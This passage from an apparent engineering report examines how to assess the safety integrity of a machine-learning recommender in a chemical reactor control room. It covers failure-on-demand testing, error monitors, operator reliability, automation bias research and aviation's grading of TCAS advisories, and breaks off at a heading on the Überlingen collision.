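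Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, even if each version gets a complete test with fresh demands. A model with a PFD of 0.1 has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 demands by luck. If a team trains 20 such versions and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. The team then installs that version with a certificate that provides little evidence of its reliability. The remedy is to decide in advance how many versions may take the final test, and to make the test longer if there is more than one.

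When a model is frozen, everything that supplies its inputs has to be frozen too. Ladkin recounts a trial in the North Sea in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use those signals, but one small component relied on them for timing. A recommender could have a similar dependence on a clock or a database. A simulator that always supplies the correct time would never test the dependence on a clock.

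### A hidden kind of demand

The premises about the mix of demands are harder to justify. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that no sound evaluation would extend a result to dates the program has never processed. A result is valid only for the operational profile observed, meaning the inputs and conditions that occurred during the test. This defends the mathematics, but it also means the test cannot support a claim about new conditions.

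Suppose the reactor's model always misses losses caused by deposits slowly blocking the heat exchanger, and these make up 1% of all losses. If the model handles everything else correctly, its PFD is 0.01. A test of 299 demands in realistic proportions has about a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of containing no such losses, in which case the model passes. A test of 29 demands has a 75% chance of containing none, though passing it supports only the weaker claim that the PFD is below 0.1.

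Now suppose the plant changes its cooling water and slow blockages grow to 30% of all losses. The PFD becomes 0.3, although the model has not changed. If losses still occur 0.1 times a year, the model misses one every 33 years instead of one every 1,000. With the trip, explosions occur at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, above the tolerable 10⁻⁴, even if the operator follows all correct advice. Without the trip, an explosion occurs about every 33 years.

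The PFD alone can exaggerate the danger of such a shift. If new pumps prevented nearly all the sudden losses, slow losses could also reach 30% of the total without becoming more frequent. The PFD would again be 0.3, but the model would still miss only one loss in 1,000 years. Engineers should therefore look at the frequency of each kind of demand as well as its share.

Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions. Lundteigen compares two sources whose failure rates for pressure transmitters differ by a factor of about 50, more than the 30-fold rise in this example. If a changing error rate ruled out learned systems, it would therefore rule out hardware too. But a yearly test can reveal a stuck transmitter, whereas a hidden weakness in the model can persist through every test and is present in every plant that uses the model.

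Testing each kind of demand separately gives better protection than testing a single realistic mixture. If engineers can list ten kinds of loss, 51 failure-free tests of each (510 in total) support a PFD below 0.1 for every kind with 95% confidence. The overall PFD then stays below 0.1 however the proportions change. If slow blockages are on the list, the first test of one exposes the problem. Such a test could be one of the additional methods that a class II model needs. However, these tests don't cover kinds of loss that aren't on the list, and one that nobody thought of may be missing from the simulator as well as from the training data.

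Experience at other plants can extend the list, but pooling it has limits. Daniels and Tudor doubt that running a million copies for an hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two equivalent for well-defined trials. He is right about the model's calculations, but Daniels and Tudor have a point about the plant, because observing a hundred new reactors for three years would not show how cooling systems fail after thirty years of wear.

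Critics of statistical evaluation prefer formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. These methods suit software that shuts down a reactor, but a trained recommender has no complete specification to check it against. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that statistical techniques could in theory be used to evaluate such software but remain controversial where safety depends on it.

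### Input monitors and confidence scores as diagnostics

If a monitor could recognise when a model is likely to be wrong, it might do for the model what self-tests do for hardware. Its diagnostic coverage would be the share of the model's missed losses that it flags. With 90% coverage, a model that misses 2% of losses would miss 0.2% without warning. IEC 61508 defines diagnostic coverage for hardware, so applying it to a model is an analogy and brings no formal credit.

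*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three types by purpose. The first checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, for example whether the reactor is running at a load the developers designed the model for. The second looks for inputs unlike the training data. The third tries to predict whether the model will be wrong on the current input, whether or not that input resembles the training data.

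Only this last type measures what a diagnostic should measure. Dario and colleagues regard unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. For example, a slow blockage might look almost exactly like the normal drift of a heat exchanger between cleanings. Both the model and a detector of unusual readings would then miss the loss, because the readings look ordinary.

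Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured the difference on photographs. Their monitor predicts when an object detector will miss a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects an image if the two disagree. They trained the monitor and set its threshold on 64,115 images, using labels that showed whether the detector had found everyone. The threshold allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. They ran the final test on 2,693 other images containing 10,777 people.

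Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the images accepted by the new monitor, which learned from the detector's actual mistakes, the detector found 84.5%. Three standard monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, set to the same false-alarm rate, raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%.

These percentages give a minimum for diagnostic coverage, though they do not measure it directly. The detector found 64.3 of every 100 people, so the accepted images contain at most 64.3 of the people it found. It found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, so those images contain at most 76.1 people, of whom it missed at most 11.8. It missed 35.7 overall, so at least 67% of the misses were in images that the monitor rejected. For the standard detectors, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 3% to 5%.

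A coverage of 67% would be respectable for hardware, but the monitor did not maintain it on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same threshold to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. On average, the detector found only 34.2% of the people in the images that the new monitor accepted, compared with 29.8% to 32.8% with the standard detectors. Cartoons are a harsher change than most plants will experience. The figure for bad weather was 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. These results do not show whether a monitor for plant data would do better or worse, since pressures and temperatures differ greatly from photographs.

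False alarms are a bigger problem in a control room than in a set of photographs. A monitor that checks the reactor once a minute and wrongly flags 5% of normal readings would raise 72 false alarms a day, while a real loss of cooling occurs once in ten years. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores monitors by the safety they add, with a penalty for each error they miss, and states that a good monitor should not reduce the system's availability. To limit false alarms to one a month, the engineers would have to lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.002%, and the monitor would then probably miss more real errors.

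Confidence scores take less work to obtain because many models already produce them. A score of 99% would be useful if 1% of the answers with that score were wrong, and developers can adjust scores to match the error rates in a test set. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) reports that scores are not guaranteed to predict failures, and that networks can be wrong with high confidence when the inputs shift. Better estimates of uncertainty exist but take more computing. One method in the review runs the network 128 times for each input, which is awkward in a moving car but acceptable in a reactor where the operator has several minutes. The extra computing does not help if all 128 runs classify a slow blockage as normal drift with high confidence.

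Some monitors predict danger directly instead of judging the model's inputs. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) describes one that predicts collisions in two race-car case studies. It predicts the car's path, and keeps learning and adjusting its margin of error as it runs. Lin and Dutta report that it catches most violations in good time and raises fewer false alarms than it would otherwise. A reactor monitor could similarly predict temperatures and compare them with the real ones every minute. But nearly all those comparisons would come from normal running, so they would be weak evidence of its accuracy in a loss of cooling. A monitor that keeps learning also violates the assumption that the version in service is the one that was tested.

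The monitor's coverage needs separate evidence, and the zero-failure formula gives the amount. To claim 60% coverage with 95% confidence, the monitor must flag 6 out of 6 independent errors by the model. For 90% coverage, it must flag 29 out of 29. If the model misses 2% of losses, producing 29 errors takes about 1,450 simulated losses. Testing the model and monitor together for a combined PFD below 0.002 takes almost the same number, 1,497. A monitor can improve the system, but splitting the claim into an error rate and a coverage saves almost no testing. Neither method tests for slow blockages if the simulator doesn't include them.

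Most monitors do not supply the figures that a PFD calculation needs. According to *CUBICS* (2026), they typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, not the probability of failure, and usually do not account for how often each situation occurs. Like a self-test, a monitor's flag reduces risk only if it leads to a shutdown or an alarm, and the engineers would have to include the reliability of that response in the calculation.

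Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid the difficulty in practice without relying on error counts. One is to use AI only where its behaviour has no critical consequences. The other is to add a simple conventional system, with the necessary SIL, that checks for dangerous decisions and blocks them. For the recommender, such a checker could block advice to shut off a working cooling pump, but it could not catch a missing recommendation unless it could itself detect the loss of cooling.

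## How much credit the operator can be given

The recommender cannot open the emergency valve, so any claim that its advice reduces risk depends on how the operator responds. Process plants faced this problem long before machine learning, because many of their safeguards consist of an alarm and an operator who responds to it. They usually assume that the operator fails on about one demand in ten. That figure applies when the operator has to act on a correct prompt. Noticing that a prompt is wrong or missing is harder, and the evidence on how well people do it is much less encouraging.

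### The usual figure of 0.1

When a well-designed safety function requires an operator to act, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes a probability of 0.1 that the operator fails to take the correct action on demand. HSE accepts that 0.01, but nothing lower, may be achievable if a plant has taken exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and keeps these arrangements under review.

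*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) sets out the conditions a plant must meet before it can credit a human response in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method in which analysts multiply the failure probabilities of independent protection layers. Even when a plant meets these conditions, Bridges, a process-safety consultant, never allows a failure probability below 0.1 for the human response.

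Analysts can credit an operator's response only if it is independent of every other layer they credit, meaning that no single failure can disable both. If the operator's mistake started the event, they cannot credit the same operator with correcting it, because the fatigue, distraction or poor instructions behind the mistake may still be present.

The operator also needs enough time to respond. Bridges adds up the time to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. The total must be less than the maximum allowable response time, which he usually sets at no more than half the time available before the process becomes dangerous. He allows five minutes for the decision if the prompt is unambiguous and the process simple, and ten if the operator has to work out the cause. He gives no credit for diagnosing a novel fault.

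Suppose the reactor's operator must open the valve within 30 minutes of a loss of cooling. The allowable response time is then 15 minutes. The recommender takes four minutes to recognise the loss, and the valve takes one minute to open. If the operator follows the advice without checking it, which takes five minutes, the total is 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 minutes, which is acceptable. If the operator first has to work out whether the advice is right, the operator's part takes ten minutes and the total is 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 minutes, which is not below the limit.

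HSE summarises the rules for safety-related alarms from EEMUA 191, the alarm guide of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. Each alarm needs a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant, and operators must be trained in it. The alarm must have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active.

A recommender can meet this condition only if the operator treats its advice like an alarm. The instruction "Whenever the recommender advises opening the valve, open it" makes the response invariant but leaves the operator no room to judge the advice. If the operator must judge the advice first, the response is no longer invariant, which weakens the case for 0.1. A plant therefore cannot easily claim both 0.1 for prompt obedience and further credit for the same person's critical judgement.

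Many control rooms do not justify assuming an operator failure probability as low as 0.1, even for ordinary alarms. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference abstract, recommends a probability of at least 0.5 unless the plant has reviewed which alarms it needs and shown that the alarm system performs acceptably. If operators face floods of alarms and have no written responses, giving them no credit may be better. The abstract also cites the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, where a level sensor failed and even a perfect operator would have received no alarm for the overfilling tank. An independent switch then failed to stop the flow.

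### Claims beyond a factor of ten

If a plant claims that an alarm and the operator's response reduce risk by more than a factor of ten, EEMUA requires a design that meets SIL 1 or higher. The whole function, including the operator's action, must then have a probability of failure on demand below 0.1.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors last updated in December 2020, also divides alarms at a PFD of 0.1. At or above that value, the alarm and response form a low-integrity function, which still needs more documentation, training and testing than a general alarm. Below it, they form a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, which allows such a system to include an operator. The guidance gives no figure for the operator's reliability and leaves the assessment to experts.

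Some engineers object to setting SIL targets for functions that include a person. Kenexis, a consultancy, argues that IEC 61511 covers complete automatic functions. It says that applying the standard to alarms can produce nonsense such as a "SIL 3 operator", and recommends designing alarms to the standard written for alarms.

Most SIL requirements can't be applied to an operator, who has no safe failure fraction, hardware fault tolerance or systematic capability. But a function that includes a person still has a probability of failure, and leaving the person out of the calculation would make the function look more reliable than it is. A reasonable compromise is to apply the SIL design requirements to the sensor, software, display and valve, and the numerical target to the whole function, including the operator. The operator then doesn't need to be certified to SIL 3, but any function that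 depends on one has too high a probability of failure to qualify for SIL 3.

### The reactor's chain from sensor to valve

Suppose the recommender is the operator's only prompt to open the emergency valve. The sensor fails on demand with a probability of 0.002, the recommender omits the advice with a probability of 0.02, the operator fails to act on it with a probability of 0.1, and the valve fails with a probability of 0.01. The function works only if all four work:

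PFD = 1 − (0.998 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.129

This is outside SIL 1. The recommender's computer would add about 0.002, which the rest of the example leaves out. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the chain. The tolerable frequency of explosions is 10⁻⁴ a year, and the trip has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³.

| Chain | PFD | Explosions a year with the trip | Explosions a year without the trip |
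|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.129 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻² |
| Recommender never omits advice | 0.111 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| Operator at 0.01 | 0.041 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Operator never fails | 0.032 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Operator at 0.5 | 0.516 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻² |

Even with a perfect recommender, the chain would not reach SIL 1, because the operator causes most of the failures. Halving the recommender's omissions lowers the PFD from 0.129 to 0.120, whereas halving the operator's failures lowers it to 0.080. Improving the model's accuracy therefore does little for the function's integrity. With the other parts unchanged, the chain reaches SIL 1 only if the operator's failure probability is below about 0.07.

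With the trip in place, the limit on the chain's failure probability is 0.2, so 0.129 is acceptable as long as the chain is independent of the trip. The operator's failure probability could rise to 0.17 before the chain exceeded its limit. If it were 0.5, a suitable value for an unproven alarm system, explosions would be more than twice as frequent as the plant tolerates.

Without the trip, the chain would miss its target even if the operator never made a mistake. It needs a PFD of 0.001, but the sensor, recommender and valve together have a PFD of 0.032. *Using Alarms* gives similar figures for conventional alarms. In its example calculations, the hardware alone contributes 0.045 if it belongs to the ordinary control system and 0.024 if it is SIL-rated, so neither alarm could reach 0.01 even with a perfect operator.

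### What evidence would justify 0.01

An operator failure probability of 0.01 would bring the reactor's chain to 0.041, within the SIL 1 band. HSE sets a condition of exceptional care but does not specify how to show that a particular crew has met it. Bridges offers calculation or drills as ways to estimate a failure probability. He uses them to support 0.1, but both also give an idea of what 0.01 would require.

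His calculation adapts a method from the nuclear industry. It starts from an error probability of 0.0008 for a task that someone practises several times a day. The analyst multiplies this by factors for time pressure, stress, complexity, procedures, fatigue and other conditions. In his worked example, fatigue doubles the probability, and the lack of a standard for spoken communication triples it. The operator practises the response only twice a year, which multiplies it by about another 16. The result is 0.079, slightly too high for the reactor's chain to reach SIL 1.

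Under the same conditions, an operator would need about 74 practice repetitions a year to bring the result down to 0.01, according to Bridges's formula. If fatigue, communication and everything else were ideal, four a year would be enough. The calculation helps show which conditions matter most, but the multipliers are too rough to justify a claim of 0.01 by themselves.

The time limit may rule out the claim without this calculation. Bridges cites nuclear control-room data that suggest a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and a 99% chance within 40. The reactor's operator has 15 minutes for the entire response, so 0.01 is plausible only if the operator has almost nothing to diagnose and just follows the prompt.

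Drills provide more direct evidence. In the drills that Bridges describes, a supervisor or engineer gives a randomly chosen operator a card with an alarm on it, then checks whether the operator takes the right action in time. At three chemical plants, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, every operator passed. But the card replaces the alarm, so these drills do not test whether operators would notice the alarm during a busy shift. They also lack the stress of a real emergency, so Bridges recommends doubling the observed error rate.

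With that allowance, a claim of 0.01 requires an error rate below 0.005 in drills. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 598 drills without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula used to test the model. Twenty operators could complete them in 30 drills each, which would take about 150 hours in total at 15 minutes a drill. A plant could do this, but the drills would not be independent, and an operator practising the same response for the thirtieth time is not representative of one who last saw it six months ago.

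Better evidence would come from unannounced drills that start on the recommender's own display, during ordinary work and on every shift. The plant would have to space them so that each tests what operators remember after a realistic gap, and repeat at least some of them when retraining the recommender changes the timing or wording of its advice. Some drills would also have to include wrong or missing advice, because otherwise the results would apply only to correct advice.

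### When the operator has to notice an omission

The chain assumes that nobody opens the valve when the recommender omits its advice. Plant staff might argue that this is too pessimistic, because the operator can also see a flow meter. If the operator overlooks one loss in ten, independently of which losses the recommender misses, both will miss only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of all losses.

The weak point is the word "unrelated". Human reliability analysts have a standard way of relaxing this assumption, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which appeared as a handbook for nuclear plants in 1983. It defines five levels of dependence between two successive human tasks. If the second task has a basic error probability k, the formulas give its error probability after the first task has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental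 Data*, write all five as one expression:

P = a + (1 − a)k

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The formulas describe one human action after another, so using them for a recommender followed by an operator is an extension. The table applies them in this way, with a basic error of 0.1. Its last two columns give the PFD of the reactor's chain if the recommender misses 2% of losses and if it misses 30%, as it would after the change in cooling water described earlier, when slow blockages became common.

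| Dependence | a | Formula | Operator's error after an omission | Chain PFD, 2% missed | Chain PFD, 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.120 | 0.244 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.129 | 0.378 |

Dependence hardly matters as long as the recommender misses only 2% of losses. If it misses 30%, an operator with moderate dependence still keeps the chain within the 0.2 that the plant allows alongside the trip, but one with high dependence does not. The operator's independence therefore matters most when the recommender has become much worse than its developers believe.

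Little evidence supports the levels. Yang and Park point out that the handbook assigned the values of a without a documented basis and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of a from student operators who ran a start-up procedure on a simplified nuclear simulator. The estimates ranged from about 0.20 to 1 for eight pairs of actions. Even the lowest is above THERP's moderate level and would raise a basic error probability of 0.1 to 0.28.

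Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two cases in which both actions failed. All eight pairs include at least one such case, so the sample may leave out pairs with little dependence. Yang and Park also assumed the basic error probability instead of measuring it. The estimates are a reason to distrust the lower levels of dependence, but there are too few estimates to replace those levels.

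In a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts first identify what could connect the two failures, then estimate how much the connection matters. The reactor has at least two such connections. The same normal-looking readings may mislead both the model and the operator, and an operator who relies on the recommender may stop watching the flow meter.

### Experiments in a simulated control room

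Researchers have seen the second connection in experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people who worked from on-screen procedures with 25 who also had an AI recommender. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. The plant had 80 alarms, and each participant handled three faults, two in the pressure control of a methanol tank and one that could overheat the reactor. The recommender identified the fault and advised specific actions and settings.

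Advice helped people take their first corrective action sooner. In the two tank scenarios, the average time to that action fell from 276 to 107 seconds and from 267 to 63 seconds. In the reactor scenario it fell from 190 to 117 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The saving of about three minutes in the tank scenarios is valuable when the whole response has a limit of 15 minutes.

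However, participants with the recommender scored significantly lower on a test of situation awareness, in which the experimenters interrupted each scenario to ask about the plant's current state, what would happen next and what the participant intended to do. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, so those with the recommender may not have realised what they were missing. Poor situation awareness often leads to late diagnosis and the wrong choice of procedure, according to *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), a paper on nuclear operators. An operator must avoid both mistakes when the recommender is wrong.

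*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analysed a wider set of measurements from the same experiment and found that the two groups recovered the plant about equally well, so faster action did not clearly produce better outcomes. Participants with the recommender had difficulty following its advice when many alarms sounded at once. Within this group, those who followed the advice more closely had better situation awareness, so relying on advice does not always come with a loss of awareness.

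Abbas and colleagues always treated the recommender's advice as optimal, so the experiment does not show how often the participants would have caught an error. Their loss of awareness is still a reason for concern.

The AI group was one of four in a larger study with 92 participants. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that prioritising the alarms significantly reduced errors in the reactor scenario, which had the most alarms. A plant that wants more reliable operators may benefit from improving its alarms before buying a recommender.

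Some participants also failed to use correct advice. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that several participants did not notice the recommendation at first and others skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the ordinary procedures and turned to the AI only when they were short of time. When the AI seemed to conflict with the procedures, participants tended to abandon the AI. They had only an hour of training, so trained operators would probably do better, but a plant cannot assume that operators will act on a displayed recommendation nine times out of ten.

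### How often people accept wrong advice

Mosier and Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises experiments with non-AI automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks, in which people overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. In medicine, a meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

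People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. An operator who distrusts all advice would catch the recommender's mistakes but would also fail to open the valve when the recommender correctly advised opening it.

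Recent experiments with AI advice give very different rates for accepting errors:

- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants overrode its wrong advice 43.8% of the time with one interface and 35.4% with another, so they accepted between 56% and 65% of the errors.
- In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, experienced tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong. Crowd workers did so 75.5% of the time. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, but people without AI suggestions made significantly fewer.
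- Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When people had the right answer and the AI contradicted it, they kept their answer 80% of the time.
- Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 civilians of similar age and education to identify aircraft within seconds. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9%. These percentages appear to include trials with correct advice, which made up about half, so the rates for wrong advice alone would be roughly 8% and 18%.

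One plausible reason for the lower rates in the last two cases is that people had formed their own answers before the advice could influence them. An operator who first learns of a loss of cooling from the recommender will not have formed one.

How people respond to correct advice matters as much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected fewer errors with one interface but also followed more good advice with it, 77.4% compared with 67.8%. The interface changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they could tell good advice from bad. Training the reactor's crew to open the valve promptly may likewise improve their response to a real loss of cooling but make them less likely to question harmful advice.

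Operators are unlikely to correct this through experience alone. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their trust to the quality of an AI's advice only if someone told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The reactor loses cooling once in ten years, so many operators will never find out from a real event whether the AI's emergency advice is good. Drills can provide that feedback, but only if some include wrong advice.

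Operators also need to recognise when they do not know what is happening, since shutting the reactor down is often safer than acting on a guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy helped, but participants still suspended judgement much less often than people without AI. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of the AI's errors when each correction took extra work. A control room should therefore make rejecting a recommendation at least as easy as accepting it.

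These percentages may not apply directly to plant operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it, and the three with much weaker evidence of it, all had experts doing realistic tasks. Many of the others used paid online workers who had little reason to check the AI carefully. Trained professional operators who are responsible for the plant may well do better than the averages above.

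However, operators may catch a smaller share of a recommender's errors when it makes fewer of them, so experiments may overstate how many the reactor's operators would catch. Experimenters often make the AI wrong in a quarter of cases. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, chose that rate to have enough errors to examine without making participants distrust the system. The reactor's recommender misses 2% of losses and may give harmful advice only once in several years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

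### What this means for harmful advice

These rates matter most for errors of commission, such as advice to shut off a working cooling pump. With the trip in place, explosions after ordinary losses of cooling already use up 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the tolerable 10⁻⁴ a year. If the operator follows harmful advice and loses the cooling, only the trip counts. The plant can then tolerate the following frequency of such losses:

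(10⁻⁴ − 6.4 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (5 × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.007 per year

That is once in 140 years. How often the harmful advice may appear depends on how much of it the operator follows. If the operator follows one harmful recommendation in five, roughly as in Berger and colleagues' data, it may appear once in 28 years. If the operator follows six out of ten, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it may appear once in 84 years. An analyst who has no data from drills with wrong advice at the plant should assume that the operator follows all of it, and use 140 years. A production optimiser outside the standard cannot meet this limit on its own figures, because the lowest rate its engineers may claim, 0.088 a year, is 12 times the limit.

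A plant could add a second operator to check the first. Berger and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if the two disagree, a second person decides. Across the ten datasets, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time, even though the second person had not seen the AI's answer.

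The second person had no machine to defer to, so automation bias cannot explain this result. The likely reason is that cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. For example, a slow blockage may mislead the model and both operators, especially if they all rely on the same readings. The second operator would not then reduce the risk by another factor of ten. With a basic error probability of 0.1, high dependence would give the second operator a 55% chance of repeating the first operator's mistake.

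## How aviation, rail, road and nuclear practice grade advisory software

Engineers in process plants treat the operator as a component of the system with its own failure probability. Engineers in other industries also count the operator, but some do so when they set the requirement for the equipment and others when they show that the whole system meets its requirement. If an operator can prevent harm from nine out of ten software failures, engineers can either allow the software to fail ten times as often, or keep the software requirement unchanged and include the operator's 0.1 failure probability in the calculation for the whole system. Doing both would count the operator twice, giving credit for a factor of 100 instead of 10.

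### Aviation: the level follows from the effect of a failure

Developers of aircraft systems start from the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people aboard. That effect determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously they must develop the software. The software levels in the table come from DO-178C, a standard by the US organisation RTCA.

| Worst effect of the failure | Probability allowed per flight hour | Software level |
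|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew or much smaller safety margins | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor: slightly more work or slightly smaller margins | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No effect on safety | no limit | E |

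As in IEC 61508, the probabilities do not apply to software errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that aviation relies on recognised development methods for those errors.

The severity of a failure depends partly on how well the crew can cope with it, so one that pilots notice at once and handle easily may be only minor. But software does not get a lower level merely because a pilot has to act on its output. For example, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level only provides information, but a false reading on both pilots' displays can be catastrophic in cloud, where they have little else to rely on.

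### TCAS: highly assured advice that a pilot carries out

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is aviation's closest equivalent to a recommender, and is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. An introductory booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how it works. TCAS II, the version on airliners, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and tracks their distance, altitude and direction. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the aircraft meet. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds.

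TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one advises climbing and the other descending.

Pilots have little time to judge TCAS advice. The FAA tells them to disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds, usually climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS reverses its advice, they have two and a half seconds. They must follow the advice even when it contradicts air traffic control, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. A crew that does not respond takes over responsibility for separation. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a late or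 reluctant response can cancel the protection altogether.

The pilot legally keeps full authority, but the expected response is almost as fixed as the response to a safety alarm in a process plant. On most aircraft, nothing else will carry out the manoeuvre if the pilot does not.

Regulators grade TCAS by the harm its advice could do. EASA's *ETSO-C119c* (2009), an equipment standard, classed a failure of TCAS II as hazardous, which corresponds to software level B. A later version in EASA's *CS-ETSO — Amendment 17* (2022) classes misleading information as hazardous but loss of the function as only minor, which is close to the distinction between errors of commission and omission. An aircraft without TCAS still has air traffic control and pilots who can look out for traffic, whereas wrong advice can steer it into an aircraft it would otherwise have missed. US practice has been less explicit.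 FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that the American equivalents, up to TSO-C119e, list only loss of function, and that the classifications merit review.

A recommender's omissions may be more harmful than a loss of TCAS. TCAS monitors its own equipment and alerts the pilots when it has failed, so they know to rely on other means. The reactor's model gives no warning when it fails to detect a loss of cooling.

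A high software level also does not imply a large reduction in risk. FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, counting those that TCAS itself causes. A risk reduction factor slightly above ten is at the bottom of SIL 1, although TCAS software is level B, the second-highest level. Level B gives confidence that the program follows its specification, but the reduction in risk also depends on how the pilots respond, what altitude the other aircraft reports and whether that aircraft has a working transponder.

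When setting the requirement, aviation therefore considers only how well pilots can cope with a failure, not their freedom to reject bad advice. It also relies on their response when showing that the system works, because the TCAS logic assumes that pilots will manoeuvre promptly and correctly.

### The Überlingen collision

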